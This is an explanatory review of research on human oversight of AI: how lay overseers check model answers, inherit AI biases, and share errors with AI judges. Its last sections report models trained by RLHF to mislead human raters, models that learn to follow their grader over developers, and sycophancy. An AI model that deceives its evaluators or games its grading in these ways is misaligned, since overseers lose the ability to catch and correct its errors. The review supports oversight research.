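Radiologists bring their own evidence to an X-ray, but people who rate AI answers may know very little about the subject, so it is less clear what they can add.

Bowman and others (2022) reported the most encouraging early result. Participants who chatted with a model did better than either people or the model alone on questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Bowman and others suggested that it helped to cross-examine the model, for example by asking it for specific facts or repeating a question in a new conversation.

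Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that it doesn't fit this explanation well. On the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

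Suppose a person answers 100 four-choice questions, knowing 40 of the answers and guessing the rest. They will score about 55. A model gets 70% right, both on the 40 questions the person knows and on the other 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they will score 40 + 42 = 82, compared with 70 for the model alone. The person corrects 12 of the model's 30 errors, all on questions they already knew, and doesn't notice the other 18. If a later model also gets those 40 questions right, it will score 82 by itself and the person will no longer improve the score.

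The message counts don't prove that people behaved this way. People ask more about difficult questions and also get more of them wrong, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The number of messages also made no difference on reading comprehension, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for the gain there.

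### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. On their own, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They then chatted with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

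After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Offering a bonus made no clear difference.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by AI, one for each answer. These people moved less toward the model's view, multiplying the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5 for the others. They were right more often on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement between their first and final answers was not clearly greater. Their stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether they were right, perhaps because the model is right three times in four, so trusting it usually leads to the correct answer.

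For an overseer, the improvement on wrong answers may matter more than the lack of improvement overall. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It also differs from Jain and colleagues' result, where two opposing fact-checks brought no clear benefit whether the AI was right or wrong. People in this experiment could question the model after reading the arguments, which may have made the arguments more useful.

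Across both groups, people answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat, so people could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. The remaining 12 involved luck, slips or outside knowledge.

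Those 40 cases show that untrained people can sometimes catch a model's errors on subjects they don't know. But looking for contradictions, like routing by confidence, misses mistakes a model makes consistently. It would also fail against a model that was competently hiding something.

### Research that confirms the answer

The people in that experiment could not look anything up. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had done well on a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested investigating.

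The extra questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them, and did slightly worse in the first wave of the study. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the questions would have led a non-expert to something useful.

More troublingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after checking it, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when the researchers paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims.

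A wrong answer can contain many true claims, so confirming one claim is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 95% of the claims in GPT-4's right answers are true, and 80% of those in its wrong answers. Finding that one claim is true should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, which raises a 75% probability to only 78%. Finding that it is false should multiply the odds by 5 ÷ 20, or one quarter, which lowers the probability from 75% to 43%. Overseers would therefore learn more by looking for the claim most likely to be false.

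Ten other people answered the same questions using web searches but no AI. They averaged 73%, almost exactly the same as those who had read GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The ten people's scores were spread about three times as widely as those of people who had only GPT-4's answer, which suggests that the AI's answer moved both strong and weak researchers towards its own score of 75%. The ten were not randomly assigned, however, and the group is much too small to show that people are better off alone.

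Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the system's answer may not fully prevent overseers from favouring it, because they may be able to guess what it is. For example, if an AI company asks its staff to judge whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its goals, they already know what the model will claim, and the company may prefer them to believe it.

### When people are right and the AI is wrong

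Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, mostly on decision-making. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams tended to do best where the person alone was better than the AI. That case matters less for AI oversight, where people want help because the model is more capable than they are.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 1,886 items from nine existing collections. The items included expert-level science questions, facts to look up, questions about long texts, and conversations or records in which someone, often an AI, might be acting deceptively. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the items without help, with at least three people answering each one. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the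 researchers used its most common answer. Rishub Jain, who led the fact-checking experiments, also directed this project.

The researchers excluded one collection on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining items to develop rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the people's, based on how confident each was. On the other 952 items, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, the AI's answer 68.9%, and the answer chosen by the best of these rules 69.3%.

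That gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four items, and a study of this size would have had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. The gain is also smaller than the 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues got from unaided raters on fact-checking alone.

One reason is that the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule would have raised accuracy to no more than about 78%. The actual rules fell far short of that because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. On the deception items, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

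People also seemed to have most to offer on those items. In one collection, Hidden Agenda, they outscored the AI by 83.3% to 81.7%. They noticed social manipulation, such as a chatbot steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The AI was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as educational material. A rule that sent each kind of threat to whoever was better at noticing it might work better than one based on confidence. However, Xu and colleagues found this pattern by looking through the results afterwards, so someone would have to test the rule on new items.

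### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split the question into subtasks and answered them, people helped with those on which it was less confident, and the AI combined the results into a final answer. The table shows the accuracy of individual answers on 122 test items, or of the combined answer for the subtask method.

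| Who answered | All 122 items | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two AI answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| AI and people, by subtask | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by almost ten points, to just above the AI's own. About two-thirds of that gain came from items the AI got right, although there were fewer of these. On the items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time on those items. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected both suggestions. Adopting a suggestion could still lead to a right answer because the second one was sometimes correct.

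Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. On average, it doesn't meet the definition used here, because people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had alone. The two answers mostly failed to help where people needed help, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters became less accurate on the AI's errors when they saw its full reasoning and verdicts. Xu and colleagues did find that people did worse on some individual questions, especially tedious ones, where they seemed to accept a wrong suggestion instead of working carefully. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

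The suggestions seem to help less when three people vote. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% for unaided people, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% for people who saw the two suggestions. The gain from the suggestions therefore shrank from about ten points to about three, as we would expect if they made people's answers more alike. With 122 items, this is only a hint.

Splitting questions into subtasks helped in some collections, but the majority vote was wrong on all 17 deception items in the test. The AI had divided up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks covered whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask correctly without ever considering that question. This is a clear example of the critics' worry that an assistant decides what the overseer looks at. It also shows why a person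 chooses the subquestions in iterated amplification.

### People new to the job

Most of the people who judged AI answers in these experiments were neither experts nor experienced overseers. Xu and colleagues gave participants an hour for up to 17 questions, and participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study answered four. The freelancers in the second study worked much longer, but few had professional experience in medicine or law. Xu and colleagues expect that experts could give quite different results, particularly on advanced science, where lay people have little chance of correcting anything. The 8.9% figure therefore applies to lay people working with one model, and a team of specialists might find many more of the model's errors.

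Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem. The professional radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment still double-counted evidence, even though about 60% of them had used AI tools before. But they were new to this particular AI. Someone who works with one system for a year might learn which of its answers to distrust, especially with regular feedback on the errors they missed. They might also watch it less closely after months in which it was nearly always right. Short experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

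GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several years old, and GPT-5-mini was never the strongest model of its generation. The errors that a stronger model still makes are probably harder for lay people to recognise.

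## Whether coached overseers come to share the system's mistakes

An overseer who only copies the assistant's wrong answers can do better as soon as it is turned off, but one who has learned the system's mistakes will keep making them in the same cases where the system does. Having that overseer judge each case before seeing the system's answer would protect less than it seems to, because the overseer's own opinion would already contain the system's errors.

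The best evidence on this comes from lay people doing simple visual tasks, not from people who check AI for a living. In these tasks, researchers can make an AI err in a particular way and see whether people later err the same way.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour had more cells. A fictitious AI labelled each picture positive or negative. It was right on 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light.

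In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people, switched the AI off partway through or introduced it late. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

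| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, a little under half of the extra errors remained after the AI was gone. In Experiment 3, most of them did.

Carelessness can't explain this. Pictures with 60% dark cells should be about as hard as those with 40%, and the AI always labelled them correctly. People who had used the AI in Experiment 2 later misjudged only 2% of them. That allows a rough version of Ghanem's ratio, which divides an overseer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors from elsewhere:

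after using the AI: 18% ÷ 2% = 9

without ever using it: 5% ÷ 3% = 1.7

The ratios are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but the difference is large. These people were still good at the task overall and had become worse only where the AI was wrong.

They also applied the AI's mistake to new cases. Some pictures in the unaided phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so no answer was correct. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of five such pictures in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't. In Experiment 3 the figures were 3.7 and 2.7.

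People who had first judged 40 pictures almost perfectly by themselves still made as many of the AI's errors as other participants once they had its advice. Noticing that the AI made mistakes didn't help much either, since 81% of the people in Experiment 3 said they had noticed some.

The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, though, so some people may have been slow to resume checking carefully. Vicente and Matute consider both this explanation and the possibility that people had learned a wrong rule. The results also varied widely between people, which suggests that a minority made most of the errors. An experienced overseer would have firmer habits than someone who learned a rule ten minutes ago. But the rule in the experiment was explicit and easy to apply, whereas an overseer checking a difficult proof may have much less to rely on.

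### Does a warning help?

The same two researchers repeated the experiment with warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the largest of its three studies, 243 people worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI after reading that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. The AI again got one kind of picture wrong every time.

| Group | Errors on those pictures, AI on | Errors on those pictures, AI off |
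|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The unwarned group's result confirms that the errors persist, although a replication by an independent team would be more convincing. The warning did almost nothing while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced the errors people made once the AI was off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from those who had worked alone. But the warned group didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the benefit is uncertain in this study. An earlier study in the series, with 198 people, found a clearer benefit.

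People who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but they still didn't know when it was wrong. Employers who tell overseers a system's error rate, as many guidelines recommend, may therefore be telling them something they could work out for themselves.

There is a little evidence from professionals. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and others in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and others believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and unintentionally adopted them. A case study can't establish the cause, but the clinicians were experts doing their own jobs.

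### How a slight bias grows

An AI can also pick up a bias from people, amplify it and pass it on to other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53.1% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65.3% of new sets.

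Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. For every set, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Other groups saw people's answers instead, or saw one kind of answer but believed it was the other kind. The table shows how often each group chose "sad" *before* seeing the model's or another person's answer for that set.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | First block | Last block |
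|---|---|---|---|
| AI's | AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's | AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | People's | No clear change | No clear change |

Both the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI made people more biased. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person.

The most important detail for oversight is that everyone judged each case before seeing the system's advice on it, so the bias in these answers came from advice on earlier cases. If an employer stores overseers' first answers on the assumption that they are independent, those answers might reflect the system's opinion a little more every week.

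People are also bad at noticing this influence. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by about 25 points, and people's own estimates drifted up by about two points while they worked with it. In a longer follow-up, the bias reached five points. Participants believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had influenced them equally.

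In these two tasks the AI was still giving answers between judgments, so the results don't show what happens after it is gone. In a third experiment, which comes closer to testing this, Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of "financial managers" from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of them white men. Asked afterwards which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who looked at abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no such increase. How long any of these effects last is still unknown.

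### When becoming alike is harmless

The accurate algorithm in the dot experiment also changed people's judgment, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People who learn from the same accurate source will become more alike, which is not a problem. A hypothetical example with two overseers and 100 errors shows when similarity is a problem.

| | Each overseer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
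| Before coaching | 30 | 20 |
| Coaching that teaches them to find more errors | 10 | 10 |
| Coaching that teaches them the same blind spots | 30 | 28 |

After the useful coaching, the two overseers miss exactly the same errors, which makes them very similar by most measures, but only half as many errors get past both. The harmful coaching leaves each person's catch rate unchanged, but 40% more errors get past both. Judged by similarity alone, the useful coaching would seem more dangerous.

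Most research on homogenization measures similarity in style or opinion, so it is weak evidence of which kind of coaching has taken place. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. That is a loss, but it isn't a factual mistake. The growing similarity of call-centre workers' messages is limited as evidence for the same reason.

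*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant can shift people's opinions, which are close to what an overseer contributes. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and shifted the views they expressed in a survey afterwards. By analogy, a reviewer who lets an assistant draft the report on a piece of code might come to believe the draft. But the reviewer can check the draft by running the code, whereas people often have weak views about social media and no way to check them.

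### Labels that come from the AI

People who label data for AI companies and researchers oversee AI more directly, because their labels are often treated as the correct answers when a model is tested. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested what happens when the labels start as AI suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 people to mark which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, such as New Yorkers talking about vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

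Schroeder and colleagues had some annotators work alone and showed others labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, Meta's language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made most groups more confident. Annotators adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the language models, the models' scores rose significantly.

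Suppose a model's labels match the independent majority on 70 of 100 excerpts. If most annotators adopt its suggestions on 12 of the other 30, it will score 82 without having improved. This can happen even if the annotators aren't careless. In the experiment, they failed simple comprehension checks no more often when they saw suggestions than when they didn't.

Majority voting can make the effect larger. Suppose each annotator working alone has a 40% chance of choosing a certain label, and a suggestion raises this to 60%. If the five otherwise decide independently, then

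chance that at least three choose the label, without the suggestion = 31.7%

chance that at least three choose the label, with the suggestion = 68.3%

A 20-point shift in each person becomes a 37-point shift in the recorded answer. Voting can't correct this because all five people saw the same suggestion.

These labels were matters of interpretation, so the experiment doesn't show that annotators adopted mistakes. GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed a theme that tired people had missed. The result still makes such labels less suitable for testing, because the answers in a test shouldn't depend on the model being tested. An organisation could have AI-assisted people label most of its data if it kept a separate set, labelled without AI, to test the model.

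### Why a second AI may not restore independence

If people pick up a system's mistakes, one remedy is to have a different AI coach them or check their judgments. How well this works depends on how similar the two systems' mistakes are. The rate at which the systems agree is a poor measure of that similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

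Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. Two models that are both wrong count as agreeing only if they choose the same wrong answer. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

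For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-choice questions correctly, and agree on 80% of the questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so the expected agreement is 65.3%. Their score is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42.

In one comparison, an AI judge rated a model similar to itself above a more accurate one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability.

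Language models from different companies often make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

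They also found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer that it would have given too. Judges underrate more accurate models, because they can't recognise a right answer to a question they get wrong. An assistant that is weaker than the overseen model could therefore lead an overseer both to accept wrong answers and to reject right ones.

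Choosing a model from another family helps less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Across 15 openly available models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when measured one way. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and when measured another way, that rate rose slightly.

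By the formula, if both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate reduces them to 6.3%. Someone choosing an assistant should therefore care more about how accurate it is on the relevant task than about who made it. The rate of shared errors also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

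Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a partial check for cases where nobody knows the answers. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share an error. But two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one will pass this check.

Even different types of AI may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with *decision models*, another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper tested only two decision models, and some of the apparent errors may come from conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down.

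Uncoached people are fairly diverse by comparison. On three sets of questions, Kohli's nine AI models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the equivalent figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the annotators' majority also set the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them made would count as right. Even so, it suggests that coaching every overseer with the same few models could make them much less diverse. This is an inference, since none of these studies of AI judges measured coached people.

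### From coached labels to the next model

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which overseers' judgments train the next model. Experiments support several links of this loop, though in different settings. They show that annotators adopt suggested labels, models learn biases from people's answers, and people learn biases from models.

Glickman and Sharot's face experiment followed one bias most of the way round. Measured as the excess of "sad" answers over 50%, it was 3.1 points in the first group of people, 15.3 in the model that learned from them and 11.4 by the end in the people who worked with the model. Let k be the factor by which the model enlarges the bias in its training data, and s the share of the model's bias that people pick up. Taken at face value, the figures give

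k = 15.3 ÷ 3.1 = 4.9

s = 11.4 ÷ 15.3 = 0.75

growth in one trip round the loop = k × s = 3.7

The bias grows when k × s is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. These values come from small groups and wouldn't stay constant, since the bias can't exceed 50 points. The researchers also didn't train another model on the last group's answers. Still, the formula gives two ways to break the loop.

One way is to reduce k by collecting more accurate labels. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time. When a model can't predict an individual answer from the picture, it does best by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". It answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on nearly perfect labels with the same slight imbalance, its bias stayed at three points. Human ratings of difficult AI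 outputs are often inconsistent, so a small bias that many raters share might grow in a similar way, although a language model learns from far richer data than this model did.

The other way is to reduce s by training on labels from people who haven't been working with the model. The dot experiment suggests that reducing s should matter less when the assistant is accurate, because its influence is then mostly good.

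Labels from coached overseers may also be less useful for training. Goel and colleagues studied 12 pairings in which a weaker model supplied the training labels for a stronger one. The stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes, though this relationship was much weaker after they allowed for the difference in accuracy. If the same holds for human supervisors, a model would improve less from the labels of an overseer who had adopted its errors. The supervisors in the experiment were all models, so it is too early to rely on this conclusion for people.

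### When the assistant was rewarded for approval

In the cases discussed so far, the assistant's mistakes were unrelated to the overseer's particular weaknesses. That changes when developers train the assistant on people's approval, because the training rewards any answer the overseer accepts, right or wrong.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Sixty are obvious, and overseers catch 90% of them. Forty are subtle, and overseers catch 20%. They catch 62 errors and miss 38. If training removes the errors that overseers catch, the 38 that remain are mostly subtle, and the catch rate falls from 62% to 31%. A falling catch rate doesn't always mean that things have got worse, because here the overseers are as good as before and the model is much better. But if training instead teaches the model to make its obvious errors as convincing as its subtle ones, without correcting any, overseers will miss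 80 of the 100.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found something like overseers coming to share a system's mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had between three and ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After the training, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading comprehension and 18.3% for programming. This is direct evidence about overseers, although they had no separate assistant to coach them, the models are now old, and people with more time might have done better.

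More recent work suggests that models can learn to do what their graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. The experiment did not test whether human overseers noticed, so applying it to them is an inference. But if coached overseers do the grading, a model like this might learn to do what they accept rather than what the developers want.

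People may also welcome an assistant that has learned to please them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, which found that flattering or overly agreeable answers are common among leading models and lead users to trust, prefer and depend on them more. The study dealt with personal conflicts, not with checking AI outputs. But a company that let overseers choose their own assistant, or rated assistants by how helpful overseers found them, could end up selecting for flattery and agreeableness.

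An overseer can therefore lose independence without learning anything from the AI. The covariance in Ghanem's formula rises just as much when the model starts making errors that people miss as when people start missing errors that the model makes. Testing overseers only when they start the job would detect neither change. An employer would have to repeat the test with the model's current errors every time the developer retrained the model.
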